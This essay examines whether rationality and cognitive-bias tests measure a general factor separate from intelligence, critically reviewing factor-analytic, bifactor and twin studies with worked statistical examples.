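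Weaver described the plan in the newsletter of the Brunswik Society (1999), a group of researchers who study how people judge from uncertain cues. She and Stewart would measure accuracy in a task with several cues and see whether it correlated with IQ, with success on the probability problems of the heuristics-and-biases literature, or with both. In one such task, from another researcher's study in the same newsletter, people saw cards with three coloured bars of different heights, forecast how pleasant the next day's weather would be, and turned each card over to see the outcome. No formal rule gives the right answer, so people have to learn from feedback how far to trust each bar.

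Weaver and Stewart (2012) published the results in *Dimensions of judgment*. As Ceschi et al. summarise them, there were two factors, coherence and correspondence. People who scored high on the coherence factor were less prone to base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy. The bias tasks were less related to the correspondence factor, on which digit span had a higher loading. Digit span, a standard part of IQ tests, measures how long a string of numbers someone can repeat.

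The psychologist Kenneth Hammond had argued that coherence and correspondence are separate competences, and that people mostly learn coherence but are mostly born with correspondence. The two factors fit the claim that the competences are separate, but they are poor evidence that one is mostly learned and the other mostly inborn. A loading for digit span indicates that short-term memory helps with cue-based judgement, or that both draw on intelligence, and neither explanation shows whether people are born with the ability.

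Researchers have since cited the study both as evidence that coherence and accuracy are connected and as evidence that the connection is loose. A weak correlation between the factors would support both readings. Weaver and Stewart concluded that one factor is not enough to explain performance on the tasks, although cognitive skills play some part in most of them. This counts against a general factor of good judgement, but less so against a general factor of rationality. Someone may forecast the weather well through experience with the bars, so a defender could say that only the coherence tasks tested rationality.

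### Seventeen tasks and three dimensions

Ceschi et al. blamed the conflicting results on small batteries of haphazardly chosen tasks, mostly seven to ten per battery. To choose tasks more systematically, they collected 119 biases from six published classifications and analysed which biases the experts tended to group together. They found seven groups and took at least two biases from each, 17 in all. They then tested 289 Italian students in two sessions of about an hour, with the two versions of each paired problem in different sessions.

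Parallel analysis with 1,000 random data sets supported three components. The table shows the loadings after an oblique rotation. Higher scores are intended to indicate more bias.

| Dimension | Biases and their loadings |
|---|---|
| Mindware gaps | Conjunction fallacy .57, gambler's fallacy .55, availability .53, representativeness .52, base-rate neglect .52, imaginability .52, distinction bias .51 |
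| Valuation biases | Sunk costs .60, time discounting .59, endowment effect .46, extra cost effect .45, optimism −.56, better-than-average effect −.57 |
| Anchoring and adjustment | Anchoring .69, reference price .66, regression to the mean .50, framing .48 |

Most of the biases in the first group involve judging probability by how easily something comes to mind or how typical it seems. People who show the imaginability bias, for example, think they are more likely to catch a disease if its symptoms are easy to picture. The second group combines aversion to losses with optimism. People who show the extra cost effect are less willing to buy a theatre ticket after losing a ticket than after losing its price in cash. In this version of the better-than-average effect, people rate their own risk of a car accident below the average driver's. In the third group, people's judgements depend on a point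 of comparison, as when they would pay more for the same beer from a fancy hotel than from a run-down shop.

The three components explained 32.1% of the variance, but three components from random data of this size would explain about 24%. The loadings also make the tests look more closely related than they were. Seven tests that correlated with one another at only .16 would all have loadings of .53 on their own component, about the same as the loadings in the first group.

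The three components did not correlate significantly with one another, which counts against a general factor. A student who understood probability was no more likely than anyone else to resist anchors or ignore sunk costs. The minus signs mean that students who were more prone to sunk costs were less prone to optimism, so one kind of rationality came partly at the expense of another. If that is right, there was no positive manifold among the 17 tasks.

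The minus sign on optimism's loading may be wrong. Ceschi et al. report that every bias appeared in the predicted direction, yet the optimism scores averaged −54. Together, these statements imply that negative scores meant more optimism, in which case the loading should be positive. The better-than-average effect averaged 1.76, with a standard deviation of 63, which is indistinguishable from no bias. Scoring may therefore explain part of the apparent conflict between caution and optimism.

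Ceschi et al. then checked their structure with confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a structure specified in advance fits the data. The fit was good, and it improved when they allowed framing to load on valuation biases as well. But they had derived the structure from the same 289 students' data, so a real test would need a new sample. As with the A-DMC, weak correlations also make a good fit easier to obtain.

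### Whether the factors match

The factors in these studies differ in more than name, but there is some agreement. Base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy group together in both Weaver and Stewart's study and Ceschi et al.'s, which makes sense, since someone who has studied probability can avoid both. Anchoring falls outside the probability cluster in Ceschi et al.'s study, and apparently in Teovanović's two-factor solution too.

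Beyond that the match is poor. Weaver and Stewart's correspondence factor has no counterpart in the other two studies, which included no task of learning from cues. Only three of the seven biases tested by Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov clearly match any of Ceschi et al.'s 17: anchoring, base-rate neglect and sunk costs. Ceschi et al. found each of these on a different component. Teovanović et al. found only two factors, so the two solutions can agree only if one of the three biases belongs to neither. But seven tests could hardly have supported a third factor, so the mismatch may be due more to the size of the batteries than to the students.

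Ceschi et al. report that Slugoski, Shields and Dawson gave people seven bias tasks and three reasoning tasks in 1993, and found one factor for availability and another for representativeness, the tendency to judge probability by resemblance. In Ceschi et al.'s data, however, both belong to a single factor, mindware gaps. Berthet and colleagues later used the same name for one of the two factors in their battery built around the A-DMC, but most of the tests differ, so the shared name doesn't show that the factors are the same.

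Experts who classify biases by theory do no better. Ceschi et al. note that one of the classifications they used groups the conjunction fallacy and base-rate neglect together as statistical biases, while another separates them. The seven groups they extracted from the experts' classifications did not reappear in the students' scores, though some groups had only two tests, too few to form a well-defined factor.

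To find out whether two factors match, researchers need to give the same tests to different people, or give both test batteries to one sample. Until someone does this, the small cluster of probability problems is the only grouping that has plausibly appeared twice.

### Nine measures of one bias

All of these analyses assume that each bias is a single trait. In *On a generality of confirmation bias*, Teovanović and Berthet (2024) tested whether this is true of confirmation bias, which they call the most prominent cognitive bias, or whether the term covers several related habits. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports a hypothesis over information that could refute it.

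Teovanović and Berthet used three puzzles. The first was Wason's card task. The second was Wason's 2-4-6 task, in which people learn that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fit a hidden rule and have to test a guess about what the rule is. In the third, people choose interview questions to find out whether someone has a certain personality trait. The researchers adapted each puzzle to three mental processes: people chose which information to look for, judged which pieces of evidence were informative, and later said which results they had already seen. This gave nine measures, each scored as the difference between a person's responses to confirming and to disconfirming information.

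The 200 participants, recruited in France, chose confirming options 69% of the time and disconfirming options 48% of the time. The bias appeared on seven of the nine measures, but not on weighing evidence or remembering it in the interview task.

The correlations between the measures ranged from −.10 to .66 and averaged .22. The six remaining A-DMC tasks correlated at .21 on average in the 2007 study. Nine measures of a single named bias were thus about as strongly correlated as six tasks on framing, sunk costs, social norms and other topics. Either confirmation bias is a collection of loosely related tendencies, or the A-DMC tasks are more closely related than their low correlations suggest.

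Teovanović and Berthet compared five models. A single factor fitted poorly. Adding a factor for each puzzle did not help, but three correlated factors for the three processes fitted significantly better. In another model, the process factors were uncorrelated and a general factor directly influenced all nine measures, but this did not significantly improve the fit further. They conclude that biases in searching for evidence, weighing it and remembering it are "relatively independent".

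The correlations support this only in part. The three measures of weighing evidence correlated with one another at .29 to .66. The three measures of search correlated at only .13, .16 and .30, and search in the 2-4-6 task correlated more strongly with weighing evidence in the card task, at .42, than with either of the other search measures. So the evidence for a distinct search bias is weak. The process factors might also reflect the form of the question, because people answered all the weighing tasks by saying what was informative and all the memory tasks by saying what they had seen before.

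The comparison of models doesn't rule out a general factor either. The model that combined a general factor with the process factors fitted about as well as the model with three correlated factors. The three-factor model was preferred because the other estimated six more parameters without fitting significantly better. Teovanović and Berthet's better argument is that the correlations were too weak to make a reliable general factor, which concerns the strength of the correlations rather than the number of factors.

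### Noise, format and real independence

Someone who believes in a general factor can always reply that the tests were too noisy to reveal it. The strength of this reply depends on the study. It is quite strong against Ceschi et al., who measured many of their 17 biases with a single problem or one pair of problems, so the reliability of those scores is unknown. If it was .30, correcting for it would raise a correlation of .16 to .53, and the weak clusters would turn out to be strong. But random error cannot make positive correlations negative in the long run, so it would not explain the opposite signs of sunk costs and optimism if those signs are real.

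The reply mostly fails against Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov. With reliabilities of at least .70, correcting for unreliability raises a correlation of .20 to at most .29. If the biases truly correlated at .50, the observed correlations should have been around .35 or higher. Sampling error might hide this for one pair of biases, but not for nearly all of them. The students may also have been more alike than people in general, but this would lower the correlations only to a limited extent. If the common factor's standard deviation among students were 80% of that in the population, a correlation of .30 would shrink to about .22.

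The low correlation in the confirmation-bias data is even harder to explain by measurement error. The measures of search in the card and 2-4-6 tasks had reliabilities of .84 and .75, so correcting for unreliability raises their correlation only from .16 to .20. With a sample of 200 people, the corrected correlation could plausibly be as high as .37, which is still low for two measures of the same process within the same bias.

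A subtler reply is that the scores were reliable, but partly for reasons unrelated to the biases. A scale of twenty similar questions gives consistent scores partly because people have a consistent way of handling that kind of question. This consistency adds to the reliable variance that alpha measures, although it has nothing to do with the bias. Suppose two scales have alphas of .80, and half of the reliable variance in each comes from the format. Even if the two biases were the same trait, the scales would correlate at only .40, and the usual correction for unreliability would raise this to just .50. If format matters this much, we would expect both the weak correlation between two tests of search and Aczel and colleagues' finding that different questions about the same bias are not interchangeable.

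If this reply is right, a moderate general factor could be consistent with the correlations below .20. But if most of what a bias test measures reliably is the format, then scores on existing tests are poor measures of how prone a person is to the bias itself, however many factors there are. To separate bias from format, researchers would have to measure each of several biases in at least three formats, as Teovanović and Berthet did for one bias. Testing seven biases in three formats each would require 21 tests, four more than Ceschi et al. fitted into two hours.

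## Separating rationality from intelligence

Researchers give the same people rationality tests and ordinary ability tests to find out whether intelligence alone accounts for what the rationality tests have in common. They then compare models of all the scores using confirmatory factor analysis, in which a computer finds the loadings that bring each model's predicted correlations closest to the observed ones.

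### Three models

A *correlated-factors model* has one factor for the rationality tests, R, and another for the ability tests, g, and lets the two factors correlate. Suppose two rationality tests each load .6 on R, an ability test loads .7 on g, and R and g correlate at .50. The two rationality tests then correlate with each other at .6 × .6 = .36. Each correlates with the ability test at .6 × .50 × .7 = .21, which includes the correlation between R and g because the tests load on different factors.

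In a *g-only model*, rationality tests are further measures of g. The correlated-factors model becomes a g-only model if R and g correlate at 1. With the same loadings, each rationality test would then correlate with the ability test at .42, more strongly than with the other rationality test. So if rationality tests correlate with one another more than their correlations with ability tests can explain, the g-only model is wrong.

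A *bifactor model* lets each rationality test load on two factors that don't correlate with each other. One is g, on which the ability tests load too. The other, S, is whatever the rationality tests share apart from g:

score on a rationality test = (loading on g) × g + (loading on S) × S + a specific part

If two rationality tests each load at .30 on g and .52 on S, they correlate at .30² + .52² = .36, and each correlates with the ability test at .30 × .7 = .21. The correlated-factors model gave the same correlations because we can always divide R into a part that g predicts and a remainder that it doesn't.

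Researchers compare models using chi-square, which measures how far a model's correlations are from the observed ones. If one model is a restricted version of another, the less restricted model always fits at least as well, because it has more numbers to adjust. Researchers therefore test whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. If the less restricted model has one extra adjustable number, the drop in chi-square must be more than 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

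### Four rationality tests and ten ability tests

*Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) fitted all three models to the scores of 331 people aged 18 to 35 from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the city of Atlanta. Only about half had been to college, so their abilities probably varied more than those of the students in most earlier studies. The participants took three tests of fluid intelligence, three of working memory (holding information in mind while doing something else) and four of attention control, such as naming the colour of a word while ignoring its meaning.

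They also took four rationality tests. One had ten versions of Wason's card task, and another had seven conjunction problems, including Linda. In the stereotype problems, participants might read that a sample contains 996 women and 4 men, then read a description of a randomly chosen member who sounds like a man. The right answer is that the person is probably a woman. The diagnostic problems resembled the virus problem. For example, 1% of people have skin cancer, and a test for it is right 99.5% of the time, whether or not the person has cancer. Someone who tests positive then has about a 67% chance of having cancer.

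People who did better on the other tests, of either kind, gave answers further from the right one on the diagnostic problems, much as in the base-rate reversal that Stanovich and West found. Burgoyne and colleagues tried other ways of scoring the problems, got the same pattern, and left the test out of their models. They acknowledge that one could take the reversal as evidence against any underlying ability. They also report an average correlation of .24 among the four tests, but this counts the diagnostic problems' three negative correlations as positive. When every test is scored by its own standard of correct reasoning, the average is only about .09.

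The diagnostic problems were questionable because some omitted the false positive rate, and the skin cancer problem explained it in a way that could confuse people. But dropping the test, much as the A-DMC's creators dropped path independence, makes the agreement among the remaining tests weaker evidence of a general factor.

### What the remaining factor measures

The other three tests are X, Y and Z from the earlier example, and one factor was bound to reproduce their correlations. The conjunction problems loaded on it at .86, the stereotype problems at .57 and the card task at .33. Burgoyne and colleagues say that the factor mainly reflects reasoning about probability, but it may be narrower than that. The stereotype and conjunction tests had reliabilities of .46 and .69, and correcting for these raises the correlation between them from .49 to .87. After the same correction, the card task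 correlates with them at only .34 and .43. The stereotype and conjunction tests therefore seem to measure almost the same thing, which isn't surprising, since both describe a person vividly and ask which of two statements is more likely, and the description makes the wrong one seem more likely.

The card task might have had a higher loading if it had been easier. Participants got an average of 0.74 problems right out of 10, so the test could hardly distinguish poor from middling reasoners. The stereotype problems have a different weakness, which Burgoyne and colleagues concede. One describes Kurt, a single man who works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits, and asks whether he lives in a condo or a farmhouse. The sample contains about 332 farmhouse residents for every condo resident. If Kurt's description is 300 times as likely to fit someone in a condo, the two answers are about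 equally probable, but only "farmhouse" earns a point.

### The correlation of .54

The rationality factor correlated with g at .54, so the two shared 29% of their variance. When Burgoyne and colleagues forced the correlation to be 1, chi-square rose by 39.68, about ten times the significance threshold of 3.84. They could therefore reject the g-only model for these tests.

The conjunction problems account for most of this result. In the bifactor model, their loading on g was .45. Dividing that by .83, the square root of their reliability, gives .54. The correlation between "rationality" and intelligence is thus about what we would find by correlating g with the conjunction problems alone and correcting for measurement error in those problems.

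A correlation significantly below 1 is also only modest evidence that two abilities are separate. Working memory and attention control correlated at .79 in the same data, and psychologists regard both as closely related to intelligence. Fluid intelligence and attention control at first correlated at .93, which was not significantly different from 1. Burgoyne and colleagues then removed the attention test most closely related to the fluid intelligence tests. The correlation fell to .83, and the difference from 1 became significant. Leaving out one test can therefore make two factors statistically distinct. Rationality and g, though, correlated at .54, much lower than the correlations among these other abilities.

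Something other than rationality might explain what the rationality tests share apart from g. Burgoyne and colleagues warn that the tests' similar formats could have strengthened the correlations, and suggest using more varied questions and ways of answering. Reading skill could also contribute. The rationality problems were all written in words, but none of the ten ability tests measured vocabulary or comprehension, so a careful reader could do better on all three rationality tests than this measure of g would predict.

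When Burgoyne and colleagues adjusted for attention control, the rationality factor's correlation with working memory fell from .44 to a nonsignificant .10, and its correlation with fluid intelligence fell from .56 to .32. They suggest that attention control helps people hold back the first answer that comes to mind.

### The bifactor model as a restatement

Burgoyne and colleagues also fitted a bifactor model to see whether the rationality tests shared anything after removing g. All three tests loaded significantly on S, and each loaded more strongly on S than on g. Nearly all of this result follows from the correlated-factors model, so it adds little new evidence for a separate rationality factor.

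If R correlates with g at .54, then R = .54 × g + .84 × S, where .84 is the square root of 1 − .54². A test's loading on g should therefore be .54 times its loading on R, and its loading on S .84 times.

| Test | Loading on R | Expected on g | Reported on g | Expected on S | Reported on S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction problems | .86 | .46 | .45 | .72 | .73 |
| Stereotype problems | .57 | .31 | .31 | .48 | .48 |
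| Card task | .33 | .18 | .20 | .28 | .27 |

No expected loading is off by more than .02. The bifactor model has two more numbers to adjust, because it gives each of the three tests its own link to g instead of linking them all through one correlation, but this lowered chi-square only from 147.03 to 146.46. So the significant loadings on S and the rejection of a correlation of 1 are the same finding.

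The bifactor loadings still show how much of each correlation g explains. The conjunction and stereotype problems correlated at .49, of which g accounts for .45 × .31 = .14. For the card task, g accounts for .09 of its .29 correlation with the conjunction problems and .06 of its .19 correlation with the stereotype problems. In each case, g explains less than a third of the correlation.

### A general factor among override tasks

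*Rational thinking as a general cognitive ability* (Grimm and Richter, 2024) came closer to supporting a general factor of rationality. The study gave 299 people four subtests in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. One tested cognitive reflection, as the bat-and-ball problem does, and another tested whether people could judge the logic of an argument regardless of whether they believed its conclusion.

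A third subtest measured ratio bias. For example, 1 bean in 10 might win a prize in a small bowl, and 8 beans in 100 in a large one. The large bowl has more winning beans but worse odds, and people who choose it show the bias. The fourth tested disjunctive reasoning, which means working through each possibility when a fact is missing. For example, Tom is looking at Mary, and Mary is looking at Sam. Tom is married and Sam is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, even though we don't know whether Mary is married. If she is, she is looking at Sam, and if she isn't, Tom is looking at her. People who don't work through both cases may answer that we can't tell.

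Grimm and Richter report that bifactor analyses supported a general factor of rational thinking, along with specific factors for particular kinds of problem. This general factor has a different role from the one in Burgoyne and colleagues' model. It represents what the rationality tests share, so it could itself be intelligence. Grimm and Richter's evidence that it isn't only intelligence is that rational thinking predicted academic success among 191 students in the sample, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence.

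That evidence is weaker than it seems, because no test measures fluid intelligence perfectly. Suppose that only g affects grades, and that it correlates with them at .40. A fluid intelligence test has a loading of .8 on g, and a rationality test has a loading of .6 and measures nothing else of interest. The tests then correlate with grades at .32 and .24, and with each other at .48. If a researcher uses both to predict grades, the rationality test gets a weight of (.24 − .32 × .48) ÷ (1 − .48²), or about .11. It improves the prediction only because it is a second imperfect measure of g. In a sample of 191, a weight of .11 would reach significance only about three times in ten, so this explanation is possible, but the result would have required some luck.

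Grimm and Richter's choice of subtests favoured a general factor. According to Scattered Thoughts, the CART has four subtests that directly test whether people avoid miserly processing, and they cover the same four topics as Grimm and Richter's battery. The CART's other 16 subtests cover matters such as framing, overconfidence, financial knowledge and superstition. Grimm and Richter's factor is general across tasks that require people to override a tempting answer, but we can't assume that it extends to beliefs about risk or the handling of sunk costs.

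In *Rational Thinking and Argument Evaluation in Higher Education Students* (2026), Grimm and Richter report that scores on their rational thinking test correlated at .30 with skill at judging informal arguments among 149 students. This is some evidence that what the test measures extends to a different kind of task, but the correlation is too small to predict a person's score on one test accurately from their score on the other.

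### Why bifactor models fit well

Bifactor models have many adjustable numbers. Suppose a battery has four subtests of five problems each. A model with one factor per subtest needs 20 loadings and six correlations between the factors, or 26 numbers. A bifactor model gives each problem a loading on the general factor and another on its subtest's factor, or 40 numbers. The 14 extra numbers can fit patterns unrelated to rationality. For example, a few participants who click through the session without reading will get problems wrong in every subtest. This makes all the problems correlate, and the general factor will reflect those correlations.

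A bifactor model can fit well even when its general factor is very weak. Suppose that four skills correlate with one another at only .20, and that each problem has a loading of .7 on its own skill. A bifactor model can reproduce these correlations perfectly with a general factor on which every problem loads at .7 × √.20 = .31, plus a specific factor for each skill with loadings of .7 × √.80 = .63. The general factor then explains 10% of the variance in each problem, and the specific factor explains 39%. A researcher could truthfully report that the bifactor model fitted and that every problem loaded on the general factor, even though someone's skill at one kind of problem would reveal little about their skill at the others.

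### What twins add

Timothy Bates, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, reached the opposite conclusion from Burgoyne and colleagues. As Dolan (2025) reports in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, Bates analysed data from 1,570 twins in the Brisbane Adolescent Twin Study. The twins had taken a version of the CRT and tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning, and patterns in letters and numbers.

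Researchers compare twins to estimate how much genes account for differences between people. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half. Suppose that identical twins' scores on a test correlate at .60 and fraternal twins' at .35. The standard method, which NEJM Clinician describes, doubles the difference between these correlations to estimate that genes account for 50% of the variance. Subtracting .50 from .60 leaves 10% for the environment that twins share, such as their home. The remaining 40% covers whatever makes identical twins differ, including measurement error. The method assumes that fraternal twins' environments are as similar as those of identical twins.

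The same calculation works for the correlation between two tests. Suppose one twin's CRT score correlates with the *other* twin's vocabulary score at .40 in identical pairs and at .22 in fraternal pairs. Twice the difference is .36, which is the genetic part of the correlation between CRT and vocabulary scores. If genes account for half the variance in each test, the correlation between the genetic influences on the two tests, called the genetic correlation, is .36 ÷ .50 = .72.

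Twin data also help when a battery has only one rationality test. Normally, researchers can't distinguish a skill that only this test measures from random error, since both contribute to the variance specific to that test. But random error doesn't run in families. If there were a heritable skill of reflection apart from g, identical twins would resemble each other on the CRT more than their similarity in g could explain.

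RiotIQ's *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability* describes three models that Bates compared. In the first, rationality is completely separate from intelligence. In the second, it overlaps with intelligence but includes something of its own, and in the third it falls entirely under g. The third model fitted best, and adding a separate rationality factor did not improve it. Bates told Dolan that irrationality is "one of the best IQ tests available". Both intelligence and CRT scores were strongly heritable.

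The CRT's heritability doesn't help to choose between the models, since separate traits can both be heritable. Evidence that many of the same genes influence both traits wouldn't settle the matter either. *Intelligence indexes generalist genes for cognitive abilities* reports that genetic correlations between different cognitive abilities are consistently above .50, although test scores correlate at only about .30 on average. Psychologists still find it useful to distinguish memory from spatial ability despite this genetic overlap.

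The size of the CRT's loading on g is more informative. Readers of Bates's diagram in the online discussion *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability* put it at .70, and put the genetic correlation between the CRT and g at .93. At that loading, g explains 49% of the variance in CRT scores. Much of the rest could be error, because the test had only a few questions. If its reliability was .60, g would explain about four-fifths of the reliable variance. Bates's claim that cognitive ability explains nearly all of irrationality, at least as the CRT measures it, would then be only slightly exaggerated.

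A genetic analysis may also miss skills that people learn. If one twin takes a statistics course and the other doesn't, the twin method groups the resulting difference between them with measurement error. So Bates's result is stronger evidence against an inherited talent for rationality than against mindware that people acquire individually.

A shared g factor does not show that one mental ability produces both rationality and intelligence scores. If g is a single cause, genes and environments should affect the tests through g, but if it is only a summary of the scores, they can affect each test directly. *Evidence that Phenotypic g is Both Formative and Reflective* (2025) compares these possibilities in four large samples and concludes that g is partly a cause of the scores and partly a summary of them.

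### One test, and a numerical one

The main limitation of Bates's study is that the CRT was its only rationality test. S is whatever rationality tests share apart from g, so measuring it requires more than one test. The result can't show whether people who do better on the CRT than their intelligence predicts also do better on the Linda problem or resist framing. Other research has found that the CRT predicts performance on bias tasks even after controlling for cognitive ability, which suggests that some of them do.

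The CRT also requires arithmetic. Since Bates's ability tests included numerical reasoning, we would expect the CRT to overlap with them more than the card task or a framing test would. The CRT could therefore fall under g in such a battery even if most other rationality tests did not.

In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the arithmetic in the CRT from the reflection. Their study was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree jointly design a test of their dispute, and Frederick and Kahneman took part. They compared eight CRT problems with eight mathematical problems of similar difficulty that had no tempting wrong answer. If the CRT measured only mathematical aptitude, the two tests should have predicted other outcomes equally well. The CRT predicted them better, and the researchers attribute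 the difference to reflection.

Some evidence conflicts with this. In another study, a belief-bias test, which also has tempting wrong answers, was much less closely related to other measures once the researchers accounted for numeracy. They concluded that the tempting wrong answers were not what made such tests useful. Even if Meyer and colleagues are right, their result doesn't contradict Bates's, because the CRT could measure something beyond mathematics that a broad battery of intelligence tests also measures.

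### Overall scores on the A-DMC and the CART

The A-DMC has little arithmetic, but its overlap with intelligence may be just as large. Blacksmith, Behrend and colleagues (2019), in *General mental ability and decision-making competence*, regard decision-making competence and intelligence as distinct in theory but found that A-DMC scores were "largely indistinguishable from g". They recommend treating decision-making competence as an acquired skill rather than an underlying trait. This is consistent with their result, because if more intelligent people learn the skill faster, people will rank in much the same order on it as on g.

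The common factor in the A-DMC could be nearly the same as g, even though an earlier result for the overall score seems to leave more room for a separate competence. Burgoyne and colleagues report that in the 2007 study of the A-DMC, overall scores correlated at .61 with Raven's Matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence. The six tasks correlated with one another at only .21 on average, so their total has a reliability of only about .61 as a measure of what they share. If Raven's had a reliability of .81, as it did in Burgoyne and colleagues' sample, the correlation corrected for unreliability is .61 ÷ √(.61 × .81), or about .87. This is a rough estimate, and it is too high if Raven's also correlates with the parts of the tasks that are specific to each.

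*Decision-making competence* (2020), by the A-DMC's creators, suggests that competence also draws on motivation, emotion regulation and experience. *Decision-making Competence, Executive Functioning, and General Cognitive Abilities* (Del Missier, Mäntylä and Bruine de Bruin, 2012) found that executive functions, the processes by which people control their own thinking, explained parts of decision-making competence even after controlling for fluid intelligence and numeracy. Different tasks relied on different functions, which counts against a single cause for all the tasks. It is weaker evidence that the tasks measure something other than intelligence, because tests of mental control can be hard to separate from fluid intelligence, as Burgoyne and colleagues found.

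The CART was supposed to measure what intelligence tests leave out. In his review of the CART book, the psychologist Stuart Ritchie (2017) was therefore surprised by the reported correlation of .695 between the full CART and a short ability test made up of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist. The two shared 48% of their variance. (Ritchie mistakenly writes "over two thirds" in one place.) He expects the overlap to be larger with a fuller intelligence test and a correction for measurement error. If both scores had a reliability of .85, for example, the corrected correlation would be about .82.

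Ritchie suspects a "jangle fallacy", the mistake of assuming that two tests measure different things because they have different names. But Stanovich, West and Toplak had reasons to expect a strong correlation between the CART and intelligence tests. As Scattered Thoughts explains, they think people need cognitive ability to sustain the effort of overriding an intuition, and suspect that this ability also helps people acquire mindware. They say they would welcome finding that the CART measured only intelligence, since people might accept a test of financial and statistical reasoning more readily than one of obscure vocabulary.

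They also compare rationality with reading comprehension, which correlates with IQ at .6 to .7. Psychologists still find it useful to identify people who read much worse than their IQ would suggest. The comparison is fair, but such a gap is difficult to measure in one person. If the CART and an intelligence test each had a reliability of .85 and correlated at .70, the difference between the two scores would have a reliability of (.85 + .85 − 1.40) ÷ (2 − 1.40), or .50, so half the variance in that difference would be error.

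### Why the results can differ

These findings could all be true of the same population. Suppose ten rationality tests each have a loading of .45 on g and .35 on S, a separate factor that only rationality tests share. A researcher who gives people one of the ten with several ability tests will see only its connection to g, and will probably conclude that the test is a mediocre measure of intelligence. A researcher who uses all ten will find a rationality factor with loadings of √(.45² + .35²) = .57. That factor will correlate with g at .45 ÷ .57, or about .79, and with a large enough sample the researcher will reject a correlation of 1.

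Adding up the ten scores gives a total that correlates with g at about .72, even though each test correlates with g at only .45, because much of what is specific to each test averages out. The total's correlation is close to the CART's .695, yet S still accounts for 31% of the variance in the total. Neither a high correlation between intelligence and an overall score nor a low correlation between intelligence and a single test is enough to show whether there is a separate rationality factor.

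The overlap between rationality and intelligence also depends on which tests are used. A battery that gives more weight to myside bias, which Stanovich and colleagues found to be almost unrelated to intelligence, will overlap less with g. Neuroscience News' *Independent of IQ, “Decision Acuity” Predicts Broad Range of Decision-Making Abilities* reports that researchers at University College London found a common factor across several decision-making tasks in adolescents and young adults, and that they consider it distinct from IQ.

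How strongly a test of bias correlates with intelligence can depend as much on how researchers present the test as on what it measures. In the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and his colleagues report that framing effects, base-rate neglect, anchoring and several other biases are "quite independent of intelligence" when each person sees only one version of a problem. Turning these group experiments into individual tests means showing each person more than one version, and abler people are more likely to notice the repetition. Some of the overlap between rationality scores and g may therefore come from this change in format.

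The correlation can also differ widely between samples. The short CART correlated with cognitive ability at only .50, against .69 for the full version. The content of the two versions can hardly explain the gap, because they correlate at .97. The .50 comes from 372 university students who reported their own SAT scores, and the .69 from 397 online workers who took the short verbal test. If the students' ability scores had only 60% of the spread of the online workers' scores, that alone would lower the correlation from .69 to about .50. If some students misremembered their SAT scores, that would lower it further.

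Finally, researchers measure g differently. The ability test that correlated strongly with the CART was almost entirely verbal, Bates used vocabulary and reasoning puzzles, and Burgoyne and colleagues used puzzles and tests of memory and attention, but no vocabulary. Each battery measures some parts of intelligence better than others, and whatever it misses can appear as a separate rationality factor. Adding a reading test to Burgoyne and colleagues' battery would show how much of their S is skill with words.

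## Explaining what the tests share

If Burgoyne and colleagues added a reading test to their battery and still found S, they would know that their rationality tests shared something besides intelligence and reading, but not what it was. Researchers calculate factors from many people's scores, and very different mental processes can produce the same scores.

### Four readings of a factor

The most ambitious interpretation of a factor is that it is a single cause inside each person. On this view, Anna has some degree of a trait, perhaps a habit of checking her first answer, that affects how she does on every test. If a teacher strengthened the habit, Anna's scores should rise on all the tests, and rise most on the tests with the highest loadings.

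A general factor could also appear if the tests overlap in pairs, even if no single process is common to all of them. Tests X and Y might both require arithmetic, Y and Z careful reading, and X and Z patience. Teaching someone arithmetic would then improve their scores on X and Y but not on Z.

Or the skills might start out separate and strengthen one another as people grow up. Someone who understands probability can follow more of a news story about a drug trial, and may learn from it why trials need control groups. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a model of this kind for intelligence in 2006 and called it mutualism. *The Wiring of Intelligence* develops a related idea, in which new facts and procedures become connected to old ones during development. Even weak effects like this can produce correlations as large as those among rationality tests. Suppose two skills have uncorrelated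 starting levels that vary equally across people, and each skill ends up at its starting level plus a tenth of the other's final level. The final levels then correlate at (2 × .1) ÷ (1 + .1²), or about .20.

Finally, a factor may be a summary that causes nothing. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi applies factor analysis to ten attributes of cars. The first factor correlates positively with price, weight, engine size and everything else except gas mileage, so it basically measures how big a car is. The factor is a handy description, but it doesn't make the engine powerful or the car expensive. The CART's total is at least a summary in this sense. That is compatible with any of the other readings, since we can average people's scores no matter what produced them.

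If two tests correlate at .40, Anna's passing one raises the chance that she'll pass the other by the same amount under all four readings. The readings differ about what would happen if someone changed one of her skills. Correlations from a single testing session can't show which reading is right, because no one's skills were changed.

### Thomson's counterexample

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson spent decades arguing against Spearman's inference from correlations to a general ability. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he used dice to imitate test scores and argued that Spearman's evidence was equally consistent with a general ability and with none.

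A simple version needs no dice. Suppose each person has 100 independent elements, which could be small skills, habits or pieces of knowledge. A person's level on one element is no guide to their level on any other. The score on a test is the sum of 40 elements, and we pick a fresh 40 at random for each test. Of the 40 elements in the first test, we would expect 40%, or 16, to be in the second test as well. If each element has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 40. Only the 16 shared elements make the two scores vary together, so

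correlation = 16 ÷ (√40 × √40) = .40

The number of elements two tests share varies by chance. With a pool of 100 elements and 40 per test, it will usually be between 11 and 21, which gives correlations from about .28 to .52. With a pool of 10,000 and 4,000 per test, nearly every correlation will be within about .01 of .40.

The tests need not use the same number of elements. Tredoux shows that if one test uses a fraction p of the elements and another uses a fraction q, their expected correlation is √p × √q. This is the equation of the one-factor model, with √p and √q as the loadings. So if the four tests A to D use 64, 25, 36 and 16 of the 100 elements, their expected correlations are exactly those in the earlier table, which we calculated from a single factor with loadings of .8, .5, .6 and .4. Yet on average, all four tests would share fewer than one of the 100 elements.

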